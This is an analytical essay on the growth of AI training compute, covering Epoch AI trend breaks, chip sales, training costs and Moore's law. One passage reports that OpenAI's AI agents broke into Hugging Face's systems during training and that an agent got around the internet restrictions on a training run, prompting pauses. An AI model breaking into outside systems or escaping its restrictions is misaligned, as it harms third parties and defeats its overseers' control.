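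Lohn blames the slowdown on rising costs and diminishing returns. Using OpenAI's results for GPT-4, he calculated that a $10 million model would solve about 64 per cent of a set of programming problems, a $100 million model 74 per cent, and a trillion-dollar model 91 per cent. These figures are a good reason to doubt that spending could grow tenfold every year. But companies did not have OpenAI's results in 2018, so those results cannot have caused a slowdown then.

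Lohn also points out that the gaps between GPT models lengthened from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. Longer gaps do not mean slower growth if compute increases more with each new model. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of OpenAI's flagship GPT models grew by a factor of 10.9 a year. The interval is very wide, from 4.0 to 62.6, because the trend is fitted to only five models, but the series is still poor evidence of a slowdown.

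The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 may have delayed some large models, but it came too late to have started the slowdown. Sevilla and colleagues report that graphics chips in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times their recommended price in 2021, and that cloud customers had to wait for computing time.

If companies stopped publishing their largest models, the published data could show a slowdown that did not happen. Until mid-2020, unpublished models about three times larger than the published frontier would have been enough to keep growth at 6.9 times a year. By May 2024, they would have had to be about 24 times larger. Unpublished models could therefore have hidden a few years of growth at the old pace, but they become less plausible as the full explanation with each additional year.

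Epoch AI tentatively attributes the slowdown to developers using up a backlog of spare computing capacity. Before 2018, most experiments used little of the available capacity. When developers saw that larger networks worked better, they could increase training compute quickly with small but growing clusters. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to obtain.

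Lyzhov assumes that the V100, a chip Nvidia released in 2017, has a peak speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and runs at 33 per cent utilisation. On those assumptions, a training run of 10²² FLOP would need about 115 chips running for a month, and GPT-3 would have needed about 3,600. A large company might already have had a hundred such chips for other work, but few would have had thousands in one connected system. According to Lohn and Musser, the machine that trained GPT-3 was effectively one of the world's five largest supercomputers.

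This explanation fits the date of the slowdown and the difference between frontier and other models, because smaller projects still had room to grow on existing equipment. OpenAI's account of the years before 2014, when companies could not use a thousand GPUs to train one network, also suggests that capacity went unused. But Epoch AI is not confident in the explanation and offers no measurements of unused capacity.

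Building and running large clusters is difficult even for a company that can buy the chips. In earlier systems, each processor held a full copy of the network and worked on different data. Later networks were too large for one processor, so engineers had to divide them among many processors that constantly exchanged results. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, for example, occupied 280 GPUs. Mistakes also became more expensive. After training GPT-3, OpenAI found that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, but retraining the model would have cost too much.

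These difficulties probably explain the later years better than the start of the slowdown. Lohn notes that models with many more than a billion parameters often do not fit on a single GPU, but GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019, a year after the estimated break, had only 1.5 billion. However, the date of the break is uncertain by more than a year either way, so the compute record alone is not enough to distinguish the effects of the engineering problem from those of the end of spare capacity. Figures for how many chips the leading companies owned before 2018, and how many they could use in one training run, would make this possible.

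## The record since 2020

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found one more break, but only in language models, which now make up most of the frontier. Growth in training compute among the ten largest language models slowed around June 2020, to a factor of 5.0 a year from then until May 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable language models overall grew by a factor of 9.5 a year between June 2017 and May 2024, with a 90 per cent interval of 7.4 to 12.2, compared with 4.1 a year for notable models of all kinds since 2010.

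### How language models caught up

Epoch AI's explanation is that language models at first used far less training compute than the largest AI systems, then caught up around the release of GPT-3 in May 2020. After that, the largest language models were the frontier, so their compute could no longer grow faster than the frontier's.

A hypothetical example shows how this produces a kink. Suppose compute at the frontier grows 4.2-fold a year, and the largest language models start at a fiftieth of the frontier's level and catch up in three years. Their compute must grow about 15-fold a year until they catch up, and then its growth slows to 4.2-fold. The language series bends sharply, although the frontier's growth rate stays constant. Such a break is a composition effect that comes from tracking one branch of the field separately.

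The growth rates fit this account. Training compute for language models grew by an estimated 5.0 times a year after 2020, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.3 that includes the 4.2 times a year Epoch AI found for the frontier after 2018. Smaller language models could also have kept catching up after the largest had finished. Epoch AI found no clear kink among notable language models as a whole, and adding one worsened the BIC by 10.5 points.

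For the ten largest, the statistical case for a break is good, but its shape is uncertain:

| Trend | BIC difference | Error on omitted models | Growth after break (per year) | Break date (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exponential | 0 | 0.51 | 10.0× throughout | none |
| Kink | −14.9 | 0.42 | 5.0× | June 2020 (April 2019 to Dec 2021) |
| Jump | −15.5 | 0.44 | 6.7× | June 2020 (Jan 2019 to Feb 2022) |

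Adding the kink reduces the error on models left out of the fit by about 18 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the 2018 kink at the frontier. But the jump fits equally well, and Epoch AI reports the kink in its main text while favouring the jump in its appendix. Over the four years to May 2024, the difference between compute growing 5.0 and 6.7 times a year compounds to a factor of three.

Two details weaken the catch-up story a little. The interval for the language-model kink begins in April 2019 and the interval for the frontier kink ends in August 2019, so the two kinks could just possibly be the same event. Epoch AI also starts the language series in June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most later language models, because it has few earlier data. The series therefore leaves out GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system. Compute grew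 only 2.9 times a year from GNMT to GPT-3, so part of the rapid climb before 2020 may depend on where the series begins.

### Slower chip sales and steady training compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, still estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's summary of its main findings gives an interval of a factor of 4 to 6 a year.

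Growth in AI chip sales has slowed over the same period. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Quarterly sales are also uneven. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the Google chips shipped by Broadcom, which helps make them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

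The two series can diverge because developers train on all the chips they have, including those bought in earlier years. When sales growth slows, the growth of the installed stock slows later and more gradually. Suppose sales had grown sixfold a year for a long time and their growth then suddenly slowed to 2.5 times a year. The stock would still grow 3.9 times in the first year, 2.9 times in the second and 2.6 times in the third. The real surge was much shorter than in this example, but the delay is similar. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world stock triples in 2025, the second year after the slowdown in sales.

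The largest training run can also grow faster than the stock:

growth of the largest run = growth of world stock × growth of the developer's share × growth in the fraction of its chips used for the run × growth in run length × growth in utilisation.

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Because the total stock was tripling, OpenAI's share of it grew by about a third in 2025. Epoch AI found from 38 models that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Multiplying the growth in the stock, OpenAI's share and run length (3 × 1.33 × 1.4) gives 5.6 times a year. OpenAI could therefore have kept up with the 5-fold trend even if the fraction of its chips used in the largest run had fallen by about a tenth each year.

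Data on single sites support a similar conclusion. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. Combined with longer training runs, this allows training compute to grow about 4.6 times a year without splitting a run between sites. These figures show that developers had the equipment to stay on the trend, but they are weaker evidence that any did, because a company can use a larger data centre for several smaller jobs.

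### Models missing from the record

Epoch AI's summary lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. If it grew by a factor of 5 a year after Grok 4, the largest model of November 2026 would have used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The summary is partly out of date, since it lists the largest data centre as equivalent to 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, whereas the dashboard lists one equivalent to 1.5 million. But Epoch AI does not appear to have published a higher training compute estimate for any later model, so the known record has apparently not risen for 16 months. Missing estimates are a more likely reason than a slowdown, because Epoch AI says that it has limited data on closed frontier models (those whose developers keep the details secret) after early 2025. But missing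 estimates would also hide a real slowdown.

Because compute estimates are rough, a break would take a long time to detect. If growth fell from 5 to 2.5 times a year, the largest models would fall behind the old trend by another factor of two each year. The gap would exceed the error of a single estimate after about 1.6 years if Epoch AI grades the estimate "confident", 3.3 years if "likely" and about five if "speculative". Averaging over many models helps, but can still leave wide uncertainty. In 2024 Epoch AI had more than two years of new data since its previous study, yet its interval for the growth of notable models over that period ran from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year.

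A newer flagship model need not be larger, either. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Figures OpenAI published in November 2026 are consistent with this. They concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes comparing developers' progress at this stage by log-perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better. GPT-4 scores about 0.91, which means, assuming natural logarithms, that it typically gave the right token a probability of about 40 per cent.

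The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scores little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, and that GPT-4.5 scores about as well as the much newer GPT-5.5. OpenAI evidently made most of its progress between 2023 and late 2025 in later stages of training.

Those stages rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and developers adjust it according to how well it did. Generating the attempts takes computation, and analysts must decide whether to count it as training compute, as they must with AlphaGo Zero's simulated games. If some developers report, or analysts estimate, only pretraining compute, a shift of computing power to reinforcement learning will look like a slowdown.

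Developers also use more of their chips outside final training runs, to run experiments, serve customers and operate AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, has recently doubled about every month. Training compute by definition excludes these uses, so its growth could slow while the computing power behind new models kept growing.

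OpenAI's log-perplexity figures may also contain a break. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyse them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample from OpenAI's own code. A fit with two straight segments puts the break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster.

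This could be indirect evidence that OpenAI's training compute jumped in 2026, since larger training runs generally lower log-perplexity, but better algorithms and data lower it too. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI credits the change mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and partly to automated research. The article does not specify how much of the gain came from compute.

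The sevenfold ratio also depends on a slow first segment that was hardly steady. Log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, roughly the whole decline that the fitted line spreads over three years. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written on AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small, and it changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the scores. The step from GPT-5.2 to the models of 2026 looks too large to be only an artefact, but a slope based on less than a year of models could easily change.

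### Faster progress in capability

Capabilities have sped up more clearly than compute. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, began rising faster in April 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this index and GPT-5 scores 150. According to the dashboard, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The rate for models without this ability is 6 points a year.

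The two rates overlap in time. The slower line continues beyond September 2024, and Epoch AI's list of record-setting non-reasoning models includes GPT-4.5, from February 2025. As with language models in 2020, one branch of the field follows a different trend from the rest, but this time the new branch overtook the old one and kept its faster pace. Epoch AI compared several curves on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted those three best, with a jump between the lines and a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

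The April 2024 break, which Epoch AI now estimates was a 90 per cent acceleration, came months before the first reasoning model. Epoch AI also finds a smaller acceleration, of 40 per cent, in METR's time horizon in October 2024. The time horizon is the length of task that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Training compute has no known break in 2024. Reinforcement learning became more important at about this time, which is a plausible reason why progress sped up while compute grew at a steady rate.

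METR has since reported a later speed-up at one company. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes the main result. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to the data organisation Globaia, the slope rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. (The TasteVal scan for a break in AI research skill chose a date only two months later.)

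METR is confident that the change was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute", and thinks that AI assistance with research now accounts for most of it. Steady fivefold annual growth in training compute would still have contributed to progress both before and after October 2025, but METR found that this contribution did not speed up.

Outsiders have to take this largely on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR saw detailed figures for Anthropic's models, but the public version leaves them out, so it can't be used to add those models to the compute record.

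dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of the index scores and found that they also fit a jump at the release of Claude Mythos, a larger model than its predecessors, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. This matters because a jump could come from a single unusually large training run. METR argues against a jump alone, but a jump followed by a smaller increase in slope is harder to rule out.

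nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, offers an explanation based on composition. The 2024 break was a speed-up by OpenAI, which then dominated the frontier, while Anthropic's models showed no change until late 2025. Each company roughly doubled its pace once. On this reading, Anthropic's break could be the late arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning, with AI assistance playing a smaller part than METR believes. Adding other companies' models does lower METR's estimate of the speed-up, from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR replies that this lower figure would be closer to the truth if Anthropic had been behind the frontier in 2025, but too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

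None of these explanations requires faster growth in training compute, so capability is a poor guide to breaks in the compute record. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links the two more closely by assuming that compute, rather than research labour, is the main limit on progress. Under that assumption, slower growth in compute means slower growth in time horizons. The paper notes that this holds only while compute remains the bottleneck. If METR is right that AI assistance has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, the assumption may no longer hold there.

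### Possible causes of the next slowdown

Training runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely. A developer who starts a run early has more time to train but is committed to older chips and methods, while one who waits can start with better ones and may overtake. Suppose the finishing date is fixed and the combined benefit of better hardware and algorithms grows exponentially at a rate g. The useful result of a run of length L is then proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is highest when

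L = 1 ÷ g.

Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 a year and that hardware improvements multiply computing per dollar by 1.35 a year. The combined growth rate is then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year, and the longest worthwhile training run is L = 1/g, or about 0.71 years. This matches Epoch AI's median estimate of 8.6 months. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

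If run length then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year. Epoch AI attributes a larger share of growth since 2018, about a third, to longer runs, which would imply a fall to 2.9 times a year. Either kink would be hard to detect. At 3.6 times a year, the largest models would take more than three years to fall a factor of three below the old trend. Developers could avoid the slowdown by building clusters faster or spreading a run across several sites.

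Faster research would bring the limit closer. If algorithms improved ninefold a year instead of threefold (twice the rate on a log scale), the best length for a training run would drop to under five months. Speed-ups like those METR describes might then slow the growth of training compute, because waiting for a better method would become worthwhile sooner.

Leading developers may also run out of chips to take over from others. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start at 20 per cent and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. After that, their computing power could hardly grow faster than the world total unless chip production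 accelerated. If the world total grew 2.5- to 3-fold a year, it would not support 5-fold annual growth in training compute for long, even if developers devoted more of their chips to the largest run.

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 for safety reasons, after its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. In September it announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, after an agent got around the internet restrictions on a training run.

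A pause moves the trend line to the right without changing its slope, if growth later resumes at the old rate. At 5 times a year, losing two weeks lowers the line by about 6 per cent, which is far too little to detect. Losing six months would lower it by a factor of 2.2, still within the error of most estimates. Chips also keep arriving during a pause, so the next run can be larger than it would otherwise have been. This may make up the difference after a short pause, leaving no structural break.

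Lasting limits could change the slope. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown by all frontier developers, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) have supported him. Pachocki proposes that they agree on limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and pass each one only after reaching a defined milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Such a limit would restrict compute indirectly. As algorithms improved, developers would reach the same log-perplexity with fewer operations, so the largest pretraining run allowed under a fixed limit would shrink each year. Reinforcement learning after pretraining could still grow, unless the other measurements restricted it too.

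## How far Moore's law accounts for the growth

Chips improved throughout the seven decades of the compute record, so training runs would have grown even if spending on them had stayed flat. Researchers usually measure that growth by Moore's law, but they use the name for several trends with different growth rates.

### What Moore's law measures

In its strict sense, Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors per chip. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, put the doubling time at 18 to 24 months. The looser sense describes growth in chip speed. For training budgets, the most useful version describes price-performance, the amount of computing a dollar buys after inflation. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, quote a popular form of this version, that hardware performance doubles every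 two years at constant cost.

Until about 2004, smaller transistors used less power, so manufacturers could double the number on a chip without making it hotter. When this pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended, processor clock speeds stalled. Manufacturers kept adding transistors, but increasingly used them for extra processor cores, which help only with work that can be divided among them. Coyle and Hampton find that processor performance has risen about a hundredfold since 2000. Doubling every two years would have raised it more than 2,000-fold by 2022.

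Performance per dollar has grown more slowly than performance because chip prices have risen. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's GB300, sold since 2025, with the P100 of 2016. The newer chip delivers about 200 times the performance at 5.5 times the price, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Over those nine years, performance grew by a factor of 1.8 a year and performance per dollar by a factor of 1.5.

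The doubling time assumed for Moore's law matters little over a few years. When OpenAI changed its assumption from 18 months to two years, the growth expected from Moore's law fell from 12-fold to 7-fold. Either figure leaves a factor of at least 25,000 unexplained in the 300,000-fold rise in compute that OpenAI reported.

The choice of doubling time matters much more over longer periods. Between 1952 and 2010, doubling every 18 months would have multiplied computing power by about 4 × 10¹¹, and doubling every two years by 5 × 10⁸. On the trend that Sevilla and colleagues fitted, training compute grew by a factor of about 7 × 10⁹. That is about one-sixtieth of the growth from an 18-month doubling time, but 13 times the growth from a two-year one.

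### Separating hardware from spending

Price-performance is the sense that allows an exact accounting, because

training compute = operations per dollar × dollars spent on the run.

The growth factors multiply in the same way, and on a log scale the slopes add.

Epoch AI puts the cost of training GNMT, from September 2016, at $200,000 in 2023 dollars. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimate $40 million for GPT-4, released in March 2023. GPT-4 used about 3,200 times as much compute and cost 200 times as much, so a dollar bought about 16 times as many operations. Spending grew 2.3 times a year and operations per dollar grew 1.5 times a year, which together made compute grow 3.5 times a year.

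In this calculation, Cottier and colleagues define the cost of a training run as the value that the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. They assume that chips lose value as fast as newer ones improve, so a chip is worth 72 per cent of its price after a year. OpenAI needed hardware worth about $800 million to train GPT-4, twenty times the cost of the run. The cost of a run grows by a factor of 2.4 a year and the purchase price of the hardware by 2.5, so the choice of measure affects the level much more than the trend. Neither measure includes staff, who accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of total development costs in the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail.

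### Nearly flat spending before 2010

Before 2010, training compute grew by a factor of about 1.48 a year (interval 1.30 to 1.67). If price-performance doubled every two years, spending per run rose by about 5 per cent a year. If price-performance doubled every 18 months, spending per run fell by about 7 per cent a year.

Measured prices do not settle which is closer, because the measurements disagree. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, published in May 2026, prices the same amount of computing on ENIAC, the US Army's computer of 1946, and on Titan, the largest supercomputer of 2012. Its figures imply that price-performance grew by a factor of 1.51 a year, which would mean that spending per run fell by 2 per cent a year. Uncertainty in the growth of compute alone gives a range from a 14 per cent fall to a 10 per cent rise.

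Grace (2017), writing for AI Impacts, found that computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years over the previous couple of decades, before a recent slowdown. At that rate, 1.78 times a year, spending per run would have fallen by 17 per cent a year. Her estimate covers only part of the period, and she called the underlying price data "a real mess". The MIT FutureTech estimate is based on only two machines. Flat spending is therefore a reasonable reading of the evidence. A steady decline is also possible, but growth of two or three times a year, as in recent decades, is not.

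OpenAI noticed that booms and busts in AI funding hardly affected the compute used to train models before 2012. One would expect this if better hardware drove the growth, but a chart with one system every five years could easily miss a temporary change in budgets.

At Titan's cost per operation, a run on the 2010 trend line would have used about three cents' worth of computing, and AlexNet about $56, far less than researchers could have afforded. MIT FutureTech quotes a 1990 review by Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who wrote that most researchers simulated neural networks on serial computers, and that limited speed kept the networks small. Perhaps researchers mostly used whatever computer they had for as long as they were willing to wait. Training compute would then have followed the speed of a single machine, and its price would have mattered less.

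### Rising spending since 2010

According to Epoch AI's dashboard, training costs have recently grown 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying these rates gives 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the 5-fold growth observed for frontier language models. On a log scale, cheaper computing accounts for about a quarter of the growth and higher spending for the rest.

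However, the compute trend starts in 2020, while the chip figure covers 2023 to 2025 and the dashboard gives no period for costs. The 90 per cent interval for chips, 1.36 to 1.66, is alone enough to allow a product between 4.8 and 5.8. The match is also not independent confirmation, because the cost and compute estimates share much of their data.

Within those three years, price-performance grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. To keep compute growing fivefold each year using only newly bought chips, developers would have had to multiply their spending by 4.7 each year before mid-2024 and by 2.5 each year afterwards. In practice they also use older chips, which makes the change more gradual.

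The 1.49 figure may understate how quickly training became cheaper. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long shows no improvement. Training compute counts operations regardless of how long the numbers are. A developer who moved from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could get up to twice as much training compute per dollar, and the index would not rise.

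Cottier and colleagues found that costs grew more slowly, by 2.4 times a year since 2016 (90 per cent interval 2.0 to 2.9). Compute at the frontier grew about 4.2 times a year from 2018, so operations per dollar must have grown roughly 1.7 times a year. That is well above the 1.38 times a year they assumed for graphics chips. The 1.38 figure, like the one in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), is for 32-bit arithmetic, whereas AI training typically uses shorter, faster formats.

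But the gap disappears without the models trained on Google's TPU chips. Google did not sell those chips when it trained the models, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate the chips' production cost. For the other 22 of their 41 models, costs grew 3.0 times a year, which implies that operations per dollar grew 1.39 times a year. Hardware's share of the growth in frontier compute is about 39 per cent with the TPU models and 23 per cent without them.

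OpenAI's 2018 post offers a rough check that does not depend on TPU costs. OpenAI believed that the largest training runs at the time used hardware that had cost "in the single digit millions of dollars". To reach GPT-4's $800 million, that cost would have to grow by a factor of between 2.5 and 4 a year.

The cost of the most expensive known training run appears to have grown more slowly since GPT-4. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* plots Epoch AI's estimates and shows roughly a tenfold rise by July 2026, or about 2 times a year. At 3.5 times a year, the cost would have risen 65-fold. The chart covers only models with a published cost estimate, so missing models may explain much of the difference.

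These estimates give no evidence that faster hardware progress caused the speed-up of the early 2010s. The annual growth rate of training compute rose by almost half an order of magnitude, while price-performance improved at about the same pace as before or more slowly. Almost all of the break came from faster growth in spending per training run.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Compute can also be split into physical parts: the number of chips, the speed of each and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimated these for frontier models from 2018 onwards:

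| Component | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of growth on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50 to 1.91 | 40% |
| Length of run | 1.53× | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6 times a year, below the 4.2 times that Epoch AI measured for compute directly. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, since papers often report one component and omit another. For models with all three components, the product grew 4.3 times a year. Chips may also have spent less time idle. Utilisation grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI left it out because only 22 models had an estimate.

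The result changes little between the top five, ten and fifteen models, although the number of chips contributes nearly half of the growth among the top five. Starting the analysis in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the estimated growth in chip speed from 1.4x to 1.6x a year. One extra year would matter less if chips improved smoothly, which suggests that occasional large improvements strongly influence the estimate.

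More chips and longer runs, which both cost money, together increased the chip time per run by about 2.6 times a year. Faster chips save money only if their prices rise more slowly than their speed, and the GB300 costs several times as much as the P100 did. So some of the growth attributed to faster chips in this split came from higher spending.

### Slower progress in general processors

Moore's law, in the sense of price-performance, has not held at a constant rate. Using US government price statistics, Thompson and Spanuth report that chip performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year from 2000 to 2004 but by less than 10 per cent a year after 2008. Grace also found that, by 2017, computing was taking about twelve years to become ten times cheaper, three times as long as before. She used the theoretical speeds of graphics chips and a collection of processor benchmark scores, and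 warned that noise could hide half an order of magnitude of progress.

| Estimate | Hardware and period | Growth in price-performance per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT FutureTech | ENIAC to Titan, 1946 to 2012 | 1.51× | 1.7 |
| Thompson and Spanuth | General processors, 2000 to 2004 | 1.48× | 1.8 |
| Thompson and Spanuth | General processors, 2008 to 2018 | under 1.10× | over 7 |
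| Grace | Graphics chips and processors, around 2017 | 1.21× | 3.6 |
| Cottier and colleagues | Graphics chips for AI at 32 bits | 1.38× | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI | AI chips sold, 2023 to 2025 | 1.49× | 1.7 |

Coyle and Hampton disagree with Thompson and Spanuth about when progress slowed. They find that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly after the mid-2000s and that the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s. Part of the disagreement is about data. Thompson and Spanuth rely on official price statistics, while Coyle and Hampton matched processors' scores on industry benchmarks to their retail prices. Coyle and Hampton cite a finding that, for about 80 per cent of US production of electronic equipment, there is little evidence that the price indexes used separate better quality from inflation.

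How quickly processors improved also depends on the work they are doing. In Coyle and Hampton's data, the time to finish a single task improved more slowly after 2005, when clock speeds stalled, but the number of tasks completed in a given time kept improving at the old rate until about 2015. The number of tasks completed is the more relevant measure for training a neural network, which consists largely of calculations that can run in parallel.

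Coyle and Hampton chose the dates of these slowdowns rather than searching for them. Their regression is a line with two kinks. They placed one in 2005, because Dennard scaling ended at about that time, and the other in 2015, partly to space the kinks evenly. They wanted the same dates in every regression so that they could compare the results. Their method can show that progress slowed around the mid-2010s, but it can't distinguish 2015 from 2012 or 2018.

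Thompson and Spanuth argue that slower progress in general processors encouraged the move to specialised chips. A specialised chip that starts with ten times the performance per dollar at one task, and never improves, keeps its lead for about six years if general processors improve by 48 per cent a year, and for about 24 years if they improve by 10 per cent. Specialised chips are expensive to develop, and a longer lead makes that expense much easier to justify. Thompson and Spanuth expected computing to divide into a fast lane for applications with their own chips and a slow lane for the rest. AI went into the fast lane, so the price-performance of general processors is a poor guide to the cost of training after about 2010.

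The switch to graphics chips would have raised operations per dollar, but a one-time gain produces a jump rather than a lasting increase in the growth rate. Even a hundredfold gain would explain only two of the roughly six and a half orders of magnitude by which training compute exceeded its old trend in 2022. OpenAI credited specialised chips with part of the growth between 2012 and 2017, but gave more weight to researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

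### The cost of one model in 1946, 2012 and 2026

MIT FutureTech's calculation holds the model fixed and changes the hardware. It assumes that a current frontier model such as Claude Opus takes about 10²⁶ FLOP to train:

| Year | Hardware | Assumptions | Cost in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | ENIAC | Construction and power over nine years, always at full speed | $9 billion trillion |
| 2012 | Titan | Construction and power over seven years, at 25% of peak speed | $12 billion |
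| 2026 | Rented Nvidia H100 chips | $1.50 per chip-hour, at 40% of peak speed | $105 million |

The 1946 figure is about 70 million times the current output of the world economy. The assumptions are slightly inconsistent, but this matters little over such a long period. For instance, if ENIAC had also run at 25 per cent of full speed, price-performance would have grown by a factor of 1.54 a year up to 2012 instead of 1.51. Inconsistency affects the comparison between 2012 and 2026 more, because it sets the cost of owning a machine against a rental price, and Titan's peak speed for 64-bit numbers against the H100's for 16-bit ones.

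MIT FutureTech says cost fell 719 trillion-fold between 1946 and 2012, but its own dollar figures give 719 billion-fold. It contrasts this with a "mere 114-fold" fall since 2012, but most of the contrast comes from comparing 66 years with 14. At the earlier pace, cost would have fallen about 330-fold in 14 years. Hardware progress after 2012 was somewhat slower but not minimal, with cost falling by a factor of 1.40 a year.

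The post then concludes that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times more than investment between 1946 and 2012, and that investment grew over 6 million times more than efficiency afterwards. A footnote gives the underlying growth rates as 1.5 times a year before 2012 and 4.3 times a year since. These look like rates for training compute, not for investment, because they nearly match the 1.48 times a year that Sevilla and colleagues found before 2010 and the 4.4 times a year that Epoch AI gives for notable models since then.

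If so, the comparison counts hardware twice, because training compute already includes the effect of cheaper operations. Dividing compute by operations per dollar gives the growth in spending:

| Period | Growth in training compute | Growth in operations per dollar | Implied growth in spending per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 to 2012 | 4 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹¹ | 0.6 |
| 2012 to 2026 | 7 × 10⁸ | 114 | 6 million |

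Before 2012, better hardware accounts for all of the growth in training compute, and spending per run may have fallen. In the later period, spending grew by a factor of 6 million, or about 3.1 times a year. That is about 57,000 times the growth in efficiency.

The corrected figures support much of MIT FutureTech's main argument, that inefficient hardware held AI back for most of its history. Many of the basic ideas were available early. Claude Shannon described the statistical prediction of English text in 1948, and Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron in 1957. But no plausible budget could then have bought enough computing to train anything like a modern model.

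By 2012, on MIT FutureTech's assumptions, the Titan supercomputer could have performed about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, some 450,000 times as much as AlexNet used and two-thirds as much as GPT-3 needed in 2020. A year of Titan's time cost about $18 million in construction and power, before adjusting for inflation. Nobody then knew how to train one network across so many chips, and few people had reason to think the result would be worth the money.

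## Breaks in the history of other technologies

Training compute grew about as fast as hardware got cheaper for half a century, but the fall in hardware prices also began with a break. The cost of a calculation hardly changed in the decades before the Second World War, then halved about every 18 months on average afterwards. The cost of sequencing DNA changed pace just as visibly in 2008.

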